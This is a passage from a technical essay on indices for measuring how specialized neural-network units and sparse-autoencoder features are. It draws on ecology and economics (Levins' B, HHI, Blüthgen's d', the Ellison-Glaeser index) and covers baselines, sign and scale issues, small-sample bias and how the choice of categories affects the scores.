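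Rescaling a unit's activations doesn't affect shares computed along its row, but it does affect shares computed down a column. If we multiply unit A's activations by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's output and the unit's Levins' B stay the same. However, the French column in the first section's table goes from 7, 7, 7, 7 to 70, 7, 7, 7, and its HHI rises from 0.25 to 0.61. Measures of localization based on raw activations therefore depend on each unit's arbitrary scale.

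### Overlapping categories

A bee visits one plant at a time, but a text can be both French and legal, and this overlap can make a unit look less specialized than it is. Suppose a dataset has 100 French texts and 100 legal texts, of which 50 are both. If a unit has an activation of 10 on French legal texts and 0 on everything else, its average is 5 for each category. Its Levins' B is 2, as if it responded to two separate things. Another unit, with an activation of 10 on every French text and 0 on the rest, averages 10 for French and 5 for legal. Its B is 1.8, even though its legal average comes entirely from texts that are also French.

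Sorting each text into exactly one of three groups (French legal, other French, other legal) corrects the first unit's B, which falls to 1. But the second unit now responds equally to two groups, so its B rises to 2. A later section covers the effects of the choice of categories.

### How often, how strongly and to what effect

The shares also depend on what the cells record. Suppose a unit fires on 10% of French tokens with an activation of 1, and on 1% of code tokens with an activation of 10. French and code get equal shares if the cells record mean activation over all tokens in each category, but French gets ten times the share of code if they record how often the unit fires.

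| Cell contains | French | Code | Levins' B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the unit fires | 10% | 1% | 1.20 |
| Average activation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.00 |
| Average squared activation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.20 |

This unit specializes in French when measured by frequency and in code when measured by squared activation, but its shares are even when measured by average activation. Levins' B is the same in the first and last rows, so the score alone does not show that the top category changed.

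Activation frequency is the closest equivalent to an ecologist's counts, but it treats weak and strong activations alike. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports a "decoupling" of occupancy and energy among larger positive gate values, meaning that how often these values occur is a poor guide to how much of the signal they carry. Suppressing them in trained models worsened the models' performance.

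A weak activation can also have a large effect on the model's output. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons, examines a neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B whose output weights point towards the word "again". Over about 20 million tokens, 67.7% of the neuron's activations combined a positive gate with a negative linear input, so most of its activations were negative. These tended to come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The activations clearly related to "again" occurred when the gate and the linear input were both negative, which was 17.34% of the time. Swish shrinks a negative gate value to 0.28 or less in size, which tends to keep these activations small. But "again" is often already a likely next word in such cases, so a small activation can be enough to make the model choose it.

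A researcher could instead measure a unit's effect directly, for example by switching it off and recording how much worse the model's predictions become in each category. The zero is then no longer arbitrary, since no change in the predictions means no effect. But switching a unit off can also improve predictions, which makes some values negative again. The effects of switching units off one at a time also may not add up to the effect of switching them all off together.

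### The usual repairs

The table compares several common ways of making a row non-negative, using the category averages of units A and G. The last column reverses all of unit G's signs, for a reason explained below.

| Repair | A | A with 5 added | G (7, 1, −3, −3) | G reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: Levins' B | 1.92 | 3.57 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Rectify: Levins' B | 1.92 | 3.57 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
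| Square: Levins' B | 1.12 | 2.58 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Count categories above 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Score each side: Levins' B | 1.92 | 3.57 | 1.28 (+), 2.00 (−) | 2.00 (+), 1.28 (−) |

*Rectifying* replaces negative values with zero. This treats a negative activation as no response, which is wrong for a gated neuron. The sign is also partly a convention. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both a neuron's linear-input weights and its output weights reverses the sign of its activation but leaves its behaviour unchanged, because the two reversals cancel. After rectifying, however, unit G has a Levins' B of 1.28 with one choice of signs and 2 with the other.

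*Squaring* gives the same score for both choices. It counts activations of 3 and −3 as equally good evidence of a response to the same category, even though they push the model's output in opposite directions. It also gives more weight to large values, so unit A's B falls from 1.92 to 1.12 even though unit A has no negative values. Hurley and Rickard use magnitudes, which also ignore sign but don't add this extra weight. Magnitudes give unit G a B of 2.88.

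*Thresholding* counts a response only if it exceeds a cutoff. Ecologists sometimes do this with diets. In *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences*, a 5% cutoff leaves the whiptail lizard with four frequently used foods out of 19, but the chapter calls the choice of cutoff completely arbitrary. A fixed cutoff has another disadvantage for activations, because rescaling a unit can move its responses across the cutoff.

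*Scoring the two sides separately* gives each unit a positive row and a negative row, so reversing the signs only swaps the two scores. The method assumes that each side has a single function. In the "again" neuron, however, a positive activation can come from two negative factors or two positive ones. The activations with two negative factors fit "again", but Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in those with two positive factors. Their tool therefore keeps all four sign combinations separate.

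None of these repairs gives unit A the same score before and after 5 is added. Subtracting each unit's smallest category average does, because both versions become 6, 0, 0, 0. But this treats every unit as unresponsive to at least one category, and it makes unit A a perfect specialist with a B of 1.

A better option is to set a separate threshold for each unit, for example at its own top 1% of activations, and count how many of those activations fall in each category. Adding a constant to a unit's activations or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change which inputs are in the top 1%, so it doesn't change the score. The drawbacks are that every unit counts as active equally often and that weaker responses are ignored. Gated neurons also require a count of the bottom 1%.

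### When most of the data is English

Suppose 70% of the tokens in a corpus are English and 10% each are French, German and Spanish. A unit that fires on a random 1% of tokens will have about 70% of its firings on English. Its shares are the same as unit A's, so its Levins' B is 1.92 out of a possible 4. This makes it look fairly specialized, even though it has no preference for any language.

Hurlbert raised this objection in ecology in 1978. An animal that eats foods in proportion to their abundance is an opportunist, however lopsided its diet. A relative index therefore compares each share p with a baseline share q, which is how common the category is. Four such indices are:

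| Index | Formula | If use matches the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hurlbert's B' | 1 / Σ (p²/q) | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler distance, d | Σ p ln(p/q) | 0 |
| Krugman index | Σ \|p − q\| | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2 | 0 |

Hurlbert's B' falls as a unit becomes more specialized, while the other indices rise. Half of the Krugman index is the share of the unit's response that would have to move between categories to match the baseline. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the Kullback-Leibler distances of the unit and the baseline from their midpoint. It never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), and it stays finite even if the unit responds to a category that the baseline lacks.

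Four invented units show how much the baseline matters. The second column lists Levins' B computed from each unit's firing counts, and the third lists B computed from its firing rate within each language.

| Where the unit fires | B (counts) | B (rates) | Hurlbert's B' | d | Krugman | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.92 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal counts in all languages | 4.00 | 3.27 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
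| Only in English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Only in French | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.80 | 0.53 |

All the relative indices correctly score the random unit as unspecialized. But Hurlbert's B', d and the Krugman index also rank the unit that fires only in English as *less* specialized than the one that fires in all four languages, because its activation shares are closer to the corpus's language shares. That ranking is wrong for someone who wants to know how many languages to mention in a unit's label. The Jensen-Shannon divergence reverses it, but only by a small margin.

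Rates give a more useful order, with the random unit broadest and the two single-language units narrowest. Averages per category, used in the first section's table, have the same advantage. Counts and totals inflate the random unit's concentration because they mix how strongly a unit responds to a category with how common the category is.

Hurlbert's B' is the Treves-Rolls sparseness from the previous section, with each category weighted by how common it is (q). If r is a unit's rate or average response in each category, then B' equals (Σ qr)² / Σ qr².

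The relative indices also differ in their sensitivity to rare categories. If 5% of a unit's firings fall in a category that makes up 0.1% of the corpus, and the rest match the corpus, Hurlbert's B' drops from 1 to 0.29. Smith's measure, Σ √(pq), which also equals 1 for a perfect match, drops only to 0.98. *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences* therefore makes the choice depend on whether the ecologist wants to emphasize rare or dominant resources. A researcher looking for a neuron that detects a rare language might want B', but one describing most of a neuron's activity would not.

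### Blüthgen's d' and the bees

The baseline does not have to come from the corpus. Blüthgen, Menzel and Blüthgen (2006), in *Measuring specialization in species interaction networks*, use the column totals of the table itself. In a table of pollinators and plants, a plant's q is its share of all the visits that anyone made. They then rescale the distance d:

d' = (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

The maximum, d_max, is the logarithm of the ratio of the table's total to the row's total. A species reaches it by visiting a single plant that no other species visits. The minimum is 0 in theory but can be slightly higher, because whole numbers of visits can't always match the baseline exactly.

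Blüthgen and colleagues tested the index on published records from British meadows and Argentinean forests. The proportion of possible plant-pollinator pairs that occurred at all was almost the same in the two places, at 0.15 in Britain and 0.13 in Argentina. But the average d' of pollinators, weighted by their visits, was 0.16 in Britain and 0.54 in Argentina. The Argentinean visits were much more concentrated in a few pairs, and one pair accounted for 20% of them.

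They also give a reason to prefer d' to Hurlbert's B' with this baseline. In an example with three pollinators and three plants, one pollinator and one plant interact only with each other. If they interact once, the standardized version of B' is 0, which means complete specialization. If they interact 50 times, it is 0.31, and with still more visits it approaches 1, the value for a complete generalist. B' rises because the pair's own visits make the plant look common. d' stays at 1, which on its scale means complete specialization. B' would have the same problem with a unit that responded strongly to a category no other unit responded to.

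Blüthgen and colleagues prove that when column totals are the baseline, the average d of the rows always equals the average d of the columns, with each row and column weighted by its total. For the invented table in the first section, both averages are 0.29. The equality does not hold for the rescaled d'. Absolute specialization and localization can move in opposite directions, as they did in European manufacturing, but their relative versions cannot when measured by average d.

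### Nine indices on European employment

Palan's *Measurement of Specialization* (2010) compared five absolute and four relative indices using 2005 employment data for 51 industries in 24 European countries. The relative indices used the average industry structure of all the countries as their baseline. The table gives some of the rankings, from 1 for the least specialized country to 24 for the most.

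| Country | HHI | Absolute Gini | Krugman | Squared differences | Relative Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Estonia | 2 | 2 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Malta | 4 | 21 | 18 | 11 | 13 |
| France | 12 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Netherlands | 19 | 14 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Poland | 24 | 24 | 22 | 24 | 18 |

Estonia was the clearest reversal, with workers spread over many industries but in proportions unlike those of Europe as a whole. The Netherlands showed the opposite pattern, with a workforce fairly concentrated in roughly the same industries as Europe's. Poland, which specialized in agriculture and food, ranked high on both measures.

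The HHI and Krugman index rankings had a correlation of only 0.29, but differences in baseline do not explain all the disagreement. HHI has the same baseline as the absolute Gini, yet its ranking was slightly closer to the relative Gini ranking (0.66) than to the absolute Gini ranking (0.62). Malta ranked fourth by HHI and 21st by absolute Gini.

The table leaves out Palan's Shannon entropy and Theil index because their published values have problems. Estonia's HHI of 0.045 is equivalent to 22 equal industries, but its Shannon entropy of 2.583 is equivalent to only 13. This is impossible for the same set of shares, since a Hill number cannot rise with its order. The same inconsistency affects all 24 countries. Palan's version of the Theil index omits a weighting that would make it a Kullback-Leibler distance, and it is negative for Spain, France and Austria, which a true Kullback-Leibler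 distance can never be. The two remaining absolute indices add little here because the Ogive index always ranks countries exactly as the HHI does, and the Diversification index ranked them similarly (0.89).

### Which baseline to use

An absolute index has the advantage of depending only on the unit's own row. Palan notes that it can therefore track one country over time, whatever happens elsewhere. One objection is that equal use is an odd standard when some industries are naturally larger than others. For neural networks, category averages or rates largely avoid this problem because they remove the effect of category size.

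Using a relative index addresses the objection, but the baseline can change. Palan points out that a country's score can change even when its own economy stays the same. Blüthgen and colleagues warn that d' is sensitive to the behaviour of the other species, and that a biased choice of species will affect the conclusions.

The problem is worse with activations because it can arise without any change in the network's behaviour. In the first section's table, the column totals give a baseline of 48% French and 17% for each other category, and unit A's d is 0.10. Suppose we multiply unit D's activations by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, so the network's output stays the same. All four column totals become 91, the baseline becomes equal use, and unit A's d rises to 0.45 even though unit A has not changed.

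A large unit also looks less specialized than it is, because it pulls the baseline towards itself. Unit D supplies 34 of the original table's total of 58, and its d is 0.17. Leaving it out of the baseline, as Palan suggests for large countries, raises its d to 1.17.

Blüthgen and colleagues defend column totals by arguing that visits often reflect what a plant offers better than its abundance does, since a flower with more nectar attracts more visitors. But they would accept independent figures where the resources are well understood or experimentally controlled. Researchers who test a network choose its inputs, so they know exactly how common each category is and do not have to infer it from the other units.

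A baseline taken from the corpus therefore avoids the objection about other units, though a change of corpus can still change the score. For the unit that fires only in English, Hurlbert's B' is 0.70 in the corpus above but would be 0.25 if the four languages were equally common. Levins' B, computed from rates, is 1 in both cases, so rates are safer for comparing units tested on different corpora, provided each rare language has enough tokens to estimate its rate. The next section examines this condition.

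## Sampling theory and simulation: small samples make units look specialized

If a unit fires only once during a test, all of its recorded activity falls in one category. Its HHI and Levins' B are both 1, the scores of a perfect specialist, whatever the unit would have done on other inputs. More generally, n firings can fall in at most n categories. Small samples therefore tend to exaggerate specialization, and for the HHI we can calculate by how much.

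### How large the bias is

Suppose a unit fires n times and the firings are independent of each other. Its true HHI is the probability that two of its firings fall in the same category. Its observed HHI is the probability that two random draws from the n recorded firings match, if the first is put back before the second. One time in n, the second draw picks the same firing again, which always matches. Otherwise it picks a different firing, which matches with a probability equal to the true HHI. On average, then:

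expected HHI = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × true HHI

A unit that uses 100 categories equally has a true HHI of 0.01. With 20 firings, its expected HHI is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, so it appears to use only about 17 categories. More generally, a unit with a true Levins' B appears to have a B of about nB/(n + B − 1):

| Firings | True B of 2 | True B of 10 | True B of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
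| 20 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91.0 |

The bias is larger for generalists than for specialists. If a unit uses two categories equally, it takes about 19 firings to estimate B to within 5% of its true value. With equal use of ten categories it takes about 171 firings, and with a hundred, about 1,881.

Solving the equation for the true HHI gives a correction:

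corrected HHI = (n × observed HHI − 1) / (n − 1)

This is the proportion of matches among pairs of *different* firings. Hall (2005), in *Note on the Bias in the Herfindahl Based on Count Data*, proposed a simple correction of this kind for patent citations, which economists use to count the technology fields that a patent's citations come from. The abstract describes the bias as downward. That is true of 1 minus the HHI, a common measure of a patent's breadth, but the HHI itself is biased upward.

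The corrected HHI is right on average but can be far off for a single unit. If our 100-category unit fires 20 times, there is a 13% chance that all 20 firings land in different categories. The corrected HHI is then 0, and Levins' B, its reciprocal, is infinite. Averaging the corrected HHIs of each layer's units and then taking the reciprocal is therefore a safer way to compare two layers.

Using average activations instead of counts doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a unit fires on 4% of inputs in each of 100 categories, always with the same activation, and the researcher tests 20 inputs per category. The 2,000 inputs produce about 80 firings. Because every category has 20 inputs, the averages are proportional to the counts and give the same shares, so the apparent B is about 45. The bias is larger when firings vary in strength.

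### Rare species and rarely firing units

In most ecological field data, a few species account for most of the observations, and many others appear only a handful of times and inevitably look like specialists. Simulations in which species pick their partners at random still produce networks that seem to be full of specialists, because observations are so unevenly distributed. Fründ, McCann and Williams (2015), in *Sampling bias is a challenge for quantifying specialization and network structure*, warn that an apparent link between rarity and specialization can come entirely from unequal numbers of observations.

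Sparse-autoencoder features have the same problem, because some fire far more often than others. The training method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) sets these differences deliberately. It sorts neurons into groups with exponentially decreasing target frequencies and adjusts each neuron's bias until the neuron fires at its group's target. The reasoning is that a monosemantic feature should not appear too often if the data is diverse enough.

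Four such groups could have targets of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, with every neuron firing at random across 100 equally common topics. On 100,000 independent tokens, a typical neuron in each group would fire about 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 times, and the average apparent B would be about 99, 91, 50 and 9. The rarest neurons would look eleven times as specialized as the most common ones, although none of them has any preference. Sampling bias alone would seem to confirm a researcher's expectation that rare neurons are monosemantic.

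### 7,700 simulated networks

Ecologists can rarely measure this bias in the field because they don't know the true network. Fründ and colleagues simulated networks instead, so they could compare small samples with very large ones from the same network. They gave each consumer (such as a bee) and each resource (such as a plant) a random trait value between 0 and 1. Consumers preferred resources with values close to their own, and a single parameter controlled how quickly this preference fell as the difference grew. Depending on that parameter, consumers ranged from using all resources almost equally to using effectively one each.

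Fründ and colleagues combined 11 levels of specialization with seven network sizes, from 4 consumers and 4 resources to 40 of each, and generated 100 networks for each combination, or 7,700 in total. As in nature, some species were far more abundant than others. They then sampled each network twice, once with an average of 5 observations per consumer and once with an average of 1,000. Five is comparable to the sampling effort in many published networks, and they knew of no field study that had reached 1,000.

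They calculated 48 metrics from both samples, including 18 that measured aspects of specialization, and expressed the difference as a percentage of each metric's range. For most specialization metrics, the average bias was between 10% and 30%. The table lists some of these metrics. The correlation shows how well the small-sample values tracked the large-sample values across networks.

| Metric | What it measures | Average bias | Correlation |
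|---|---|---|---|
| d' | Departure from the baseline | +9% | 0.91 |
| Species specificity index | Unevenness of resource use | +9% | 0.95 |
| H2' | Specialization of the whole network | +10% | 0.93 |
| Generality | Effective number of resources | −18% | 0.95 |
| Niche overlap | Similarity between consumers | −20% | 0.64 |
| Connectance | Proportion of possible pairs observed | −38% | 0.52 |
| Degree | Number of resources used | −40% | 0.92 |

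Positive bias in the first three metrics exaggerates specialization, as does negative bias in the others. The first three were among the least biased, along with the pollination service index (+13%). All four tended to be unbiased on average for fairly specialized networks, where the true value was above about 0.5.

The errors for generalists were much larger than the averages. In the most generalized networks, niche overlap was 0.94 in the large samples but only 0.24 in the small samples from networks with 40 consumers and 40 resources. Even the species specificity index overstates specialization in small samples. For a fixed number of resources, it ranks species exactly as the HHI does, and a complete generalist with 40 resources and five observations would score about 0.45 instead of 0. Small samples also exaggerated the differences between species in a generalized network. Similarly,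 a histogram of unit scores from small samples could show a wide spread of specialists and generalists when the units are much alike.

The correlations are more encouraging because the biases in degree and generality, though strong, were fairly consistent. The small samples therefore still mostly showed which networks were more specialized. A ranking can be informative even when bias makes the individual scores meaningless, provided the units being compared have similar numbers of observations.

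Fründ and colleagues also removed observations one at a time to find how many were needed. Most metrics that use frequencies came within 5% of the metric's range after an average of 15 to 24 observations per consumer, and most that use only presence or absence needed 23 to 37. They suggest a minimum of about 20 as a rule of thumb, but they tested networks with no more than ten resources, so the rule is not a reliable guide for units scored on a hundred topics. Elsewhere they suggest at least two to four times as many observations as resources, which would be 200 to 400 for 100 categories. Even with that many, by the formula above, a unit that used all 100 equally would appear to use only 67 to 80.

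### The Gini coefficient can be wrong in either direction

The direction of the Gini coefficient's bias depends on what the researcher samples. Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, found that the Gini understates inequality when a market has few firms. The Gini averages the differences between all pairs of values, including each value paired with itself. These self-pairs pull the Gini down because their difference is zero. In the HHI, self-pairs push the index up because they always match. If firm sizes follow an exponential distribution, the true Gini is 0.5, but the average for samples of five firms is 0.4.

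Multiplying by n/(n − 1), where n is now the number of firms, removes the self-pairs. Deltas found that this adjustment reduces the bias, but the remaining bias can be in either direction. The adjustment made a difference in data on early twentieth-century shipping cartels. After applying it and controlling for market characteristics, Deltas found that the relative sizes of firms followed the same distribution in large cartels as in small ones. *The Bias of Inequality Measures in Very Small Samples* (Giles, 2005) reports that the data covered 101 cartels with 2 to 24 firms each, and that the biases ranged from 4.3% to 100%, with an average of 40.1%. Those extremes match the adjustment, which raises the Gini by 4.3% for 24 firms and doubles it for two.

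Studies of units usually fix the categories and sample the firings, just as some citation studies fix a set of articles and count the citations to each. A small sample then pushes the Gini *up*. If a unit fires 20 times and there are 100 categories, at least 80 categories are empty and the Gini is at least 0.80, even if the true value is 0.

Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, showed this effect on a larger scale. They simulated citations to academic articles with a fixed pattern of inequality, in which an article in the top 1% was always 64 times as likely to receive a given citation as one in the bottom 70%. Only the total numbers of articles and citations changed, following the real totals for four broad fields between 1996 and 2014. The Gini coefficient still fell as the totals grew, and the HHI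 had a similar bias. When Kim and colleagues corrected the real data, most of the apparent decline in citation inequality disappeared, as did most of the differences between fields. The fields had very different amounts of data, with 3.4 citations per article in health and 0.24 in the humanities.

Giles also derives an upward bias for the generalized entropy indices, a family that includes the Theil index. This result differs from Deltas's because the two define true inequality differently. Giles's model gives every firm the same expected size, so any observed difference between firms is error. Deltas treats the differences as real inequality that a small sample fails to capture. Noise in the cells of a unit-by-category table is closer to Giles's case, while the simulations by Ahern and colleagues, which sampled firms with exactly known sizes, are closer to Deltas's.

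### When a few documents supply most of the activation

Real firings are neither independent nor equally strong, though this section has so far treated them as both. A unit that responds to a word in one legal contract may fire 50 times in that contract, and a few of those firings may be much stronger than the rest.

Economists have a similar problem with large factories. In the American vacuum cleaner industry, about 75% of employees worked in one of the four largest plants. At least 75% of the industry's employment therefore had to be in four states or fewer, even if the companies had chosen the locations at random. Ellison and Glaeser (1997), in *Geographic Concentration in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, designed an index that removes this effect. It starts with the squared differences between an industry's share of employment in each region, s, and the region's share of all manufacturing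 employment, x:

G = Σ (s − x)²

If each plant's location were decided by throwing a dart at a map, with regions sized by employment, s would equal x on average and have a variance of x(1 − x)H. Here H is the HHI of the plants' shares of the industry's employment. Adding up these variances gives the expected value of G, which is (1 − Σx²)H. The index subtracts this amount and rescales the result:

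γ = (G − (1 − Σx²)H) / ((1 − Σx²)(1 − H))

γ averages 0 when plants are located at random, whatever their number and size. To apply the index to a unit, we can replace regions with topics and plants with documents. Then s is the share of the unit's activation that falls in a topic, x is the topic's share of the corpus, and H is the HHI of the documents' shares of the unit's activation.

The table compares three invented units in a corpus with ten equally common topics. Each document has one topic, and each unit activates equally strongly on each of its documents.

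| Where the activation comes from | Levins' B | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 documents, all on different topics | 4.0 | −0.11 |
| 4 documents, two of them on the same topic | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| 400 documents, 100 on each of four topics | 4.0 | 0.16 |

The first and third units have the same Levins' B, but only the third gives good evidence of specialization. The first unit's four documents can't cover more than four topics, and its slightly negative γ means they are more spread out than chance would predict.

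When the categories are equally common and the documents contribute equally, γ is the corrected HHI, rescaled so that equal use of all categories gives 0, but with n as the number of documents instead of the number of firings. Suppose a unit that would use 100 topics equally fires 1,000 times, but in only 20 documents with 50 firings each. Its observed HHI is about 0.06, which gives an apparent B of 17. Correcting with n = 1,000 barely changes this, while n = 20 brings the expected HHI back to the true value of 0.01. Fründ and colleagues assumed independent observations in their simulations, and they say the sampling problems are even worse if observations in the field are not independent.

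Even when documents are used, near-duplicates can make a unit look specialized. Ellison and Glaeser describe industries whose plants benefit from being close together as if some of the darts were welded into clusters, and their index is meant to detect this. Near-duplicate documents act like welded darts. A unit that responds to one widely copied press release would have a high γ, so the duplicates have to be removed or counted as one document. Ellison and Glaeser also prove that spillovers between plants and natural advantages, such as California's climate for wine, have the same effect on the index's expected value. A high γ therefore shows that activation is clustered but not why. For example, a unit with a high γ for law might respond to legal reasoning or just to the word "hereby".

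### An average of zero still leaves chance

The second unit in the table has a γ of 0.07, although its only sign of specialization is that two of its four documents share a topic. With ten equally common topics, at least two of four documents would share a topic by chance about half the time. In an earlier working paper, also titled *Geographic Concentration in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, Ellison and Glaeser (1994) note that if six darts are thrown at a map of the United States, two will probably hit the same state.

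Ellison and Glaeser call an industry highly concentrated if its γ is above 0.05 and not very concentrated if it is below 0.02. Cassey and Smith (2014), in *Simulating Confidence for the Ellison-Glaeser Index*, tested these thresholds by placing plants at random 100,000 times for each combination of settings. The average γ was always 0, but the spread was much wider when there were few plants or their sizes were very unequal. They then checked which of the 459 American manufacturing industries were more concentrated than chance could plausibly explain.

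| Industry | Plants | γ | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing gum | 13 | 0.073 | No |
| Household refrigerators and freezers | 49 | 0.034 | No |
| Newspapers | 9,091 | 0.002 | Yes |

Concentration was significant in all but two of the 127 industries with γ above 0.05, but also in 112 of the 201 with γ below 0.02. In an industry with thousands of plants, even a very slight concentration is unlikely to be due to chance. The same would be true of a unit that fires in thousands of documents, so a significant result doesn't mean the unit is specialized enough to matter. Reporting γ with the number of documents and an interval is more informative.

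### Scoring only the strongest activations

Researchers often look only at the inputs that activate a unit most, which introduces another bias, unrelated to sample size. For example, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of autoencoders for image models, identifies a feature's concept from its top-activating images and lists the ten classes that activate it most. The study uses these lists to interpret features, not to calculate breadth, but Levins' B computed from such a list could never exceed 10.

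*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a feature's strongest activations commonly have a clear focus, while its weaker ones are noisier and less monosemantic. One feature activated most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, but more weakly on text that included a sentence about sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. Another feature, about space shuttles, also fired on "shuttle" in a context unrelated to space and on "enterprise" in the name of an aircraft carrier.

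For example, suppose a tenth of a unit's firings are strong and about nuclear weapons, and the rest are weak and spread evenly over 99 other topics. Counting all firings gives a Levins' B of 55. The 20 strongest firings are all about nuclear weapons and give a B of 1. The correction for small samples doesn't help, because a sample with only one category has a corrected HHI of 1 whatever its size.

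A larger corpus can make the bias worse. The top 20 firings out of a billion are more extreme than the top 20 out of a million, so if focus increases with strength, the same unit will look more specialized in the larger corpus. Taking each unit's top 1%, as the previous section suggested, avoids this problem but still describes only strong activations. Drawing firings at random from the whole range would better represent everything the unit responds to. Scoring weak, medium and strong firings separately would also show whether the unit's focus depends on strength.

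### Rarefaction

If units have different numbers of firings, a simple remedy is to draw the same number from each at random, calculate the index, and average over many draws. Ecologists call this *rarefaction*. *Untangling Sampling Bias From Lemur Dietary Specialization* uses it, along with extrapolation to larger samples, to judge how completely researchers have sampled the plants that lemurs eat. The study calculates Hill numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2, with 95% confidence intervals. Kim and colleagues corrected their citation data in a similar way, by resampling every year to the same numbers of articles and citations.

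Rarefaction subsamples every unit to the same number of firings, but it still underestimates breadth more for generalists than for specialists. At 20 firings, units with true B values of 10 and 100 appear to have values of 6.9 and 16.8, so a tenfold difference shrinks to less than threefold. Researchers can also use only as many firings from each unit as the least active unit has. For the HHI, the correction is usually better because it uses all the data and removes the bias on average.

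Some indices have no correction this simple. For a fixed number of firings, no formula can give an exactly unbiased estimate of entropy for all possible shares. Indices of lower order also depend more on rare categories, which small samples miss. Unit E from the second section, which has half its response in one category and 1% in each of 50 others, is an example. The last column shows the approximate result of 20 firings if its shares are used as firing probabilities.

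| Order q | True Hill number | With 20 firings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Order 2 is therefore the safest choice when units have few firings, although order 1 did better in Ahern and colleagues' simulations, which sampled firms.

Extrapolating to a larger sample also has limits. *Fleshy red algae mats act as temporary reservoirs for sessile invertebrate biodiversity* stops at double the number of samples because estimates of the number of types become unreliable beyond that point. Fründ and colleagues tested Chao1, a common method for estimating how many links a sample has missed. In their networks with equally abundant species, many small samples contained only 10% to 30% of the links in the large ones, but the Chao1 estimates ranged from 30% to 80%, so a researcher using the method could easily mistake a badly incomplete sample for a nearly complete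 one.

### Null models and confidence intervals

A *null model* shows what scores would look like without specialization. To build one for a unit, we could shuffle the topic labels among the documents, recalculate the HHI and repeat this many times. If the real HHI is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, there is little evidence that the unit is specialized. Shuffling the labels of whole documents rather than individual tokens keeps correlated firings together.

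Fründ and colleagues caution against subtracting the null model's bias from the real score, because null models assume complete generalists, for which the bias is largest. Suppose a unit uses two of 100 equally common topics and fires in 20 documents, once in each. Its true HHI is 0.5 and its expected HHI is 0.525, a bias of 0.025. The null model has a true HHI of 0.01 and an expected HHI of 0.0595, a bias of 0.0495. Subtracting the null model's bias would remove about twice as much as it should.

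A common way to compute confidence intervals, the *bootstrap*, draws n documents from the sample with replacement, recalculates the index, and repeats this to see how much the result varies. But each new sample contains repeated documents, which makes the unit look even more specialized than it did in the original sample. For the unit that uses 100 topics equally and fires in 20 documents, the true HHI is 0.01, but the expected HHI is 0.0595 in the original sample and about 0.11 in the bootstrap samples. Any set of 20 equally weighted documents has an HHI of at least 0.05, so an interval taken directly from the bootstrap scores would always miss the true value. The spread of those scores can still be useful, but the researcher has to correct for the bias before placing an interval around the estimate. Bootstrap methods can also estimate the bias. Muñoz, Moya-Fernández and Álvarez-Verdejo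 (2023), in *Exploring and Correcting the Bias in the Estimation of the Gini Measure*, recommend such corrections for the Gini coefficient when a few values are extremely large.

Testing many units at once also produces false positives. Among 100,000 features with no preference for any topic, a test at the 5% level would label about 5,000 as specialized. If a researcher picked the most specialized-looking features for closer study, many could be false positives, especially those that fired in only a few documents. Scoring the selected features again on new documents would expose most of the false positives.

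## Regrouping the same data: how the choice of categories moves the score

A researcher can change a unit's score without collecting new data by changing the list of categories. Suppose unit A fires 100 times, 70 of them on French and 10 each on code, law and recipes. We could split every category in two, such as French from France and French from Canada, with half of the category's firings in each. Or we could split only recipes, into five kinds with two firings each. Both splits sort the same 100 firings into eight categories.

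| Index | Four categories | All four halved | Recipes split into five |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Levins' B | 1.92 | 3.85 | 1.95 |
| B/k | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 1.63 | 1.10 |
| Entropy / maximum | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Halving every category doubles Levins' B. Dividing B by k cancels this, so B/k stays at 0.48. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, ln k, doesn't cancel the effect of halving, because halving adds ln 2 to both the entropy and the maximum. This pushes the ratio towards 1, the score of a complete generalist. After ten rounds of halving, there would be 4,096 categories and the ratio would be 0.95.

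B/k stays the same only because we split every category in the same way. When we split only recipes, B hardly changes, since recipes account for a tenth of the firings, but k still doubles, so B/k falls by about half. Neither correction makes scores comparable between studies that use different category lists.

Average activations have advantages when some categories are more common than others, but this problem affects them more than it affects counts. If unit A has the same average activation on all five kinds of recipe, its row becomes one 7 and seven 1s, and its B rises from 1.92 to 3.50. With counts, B rises only to 1.95, because the five kinds share the original ten firings.

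For counts, splitting categories never raises the HHI. If a share p splits into a and b, then a² + b² = p² − 2ab, which is never more than p². Splitting also never lowers entropy, so on both of these absolute indices a unit looks broader or stays the same.

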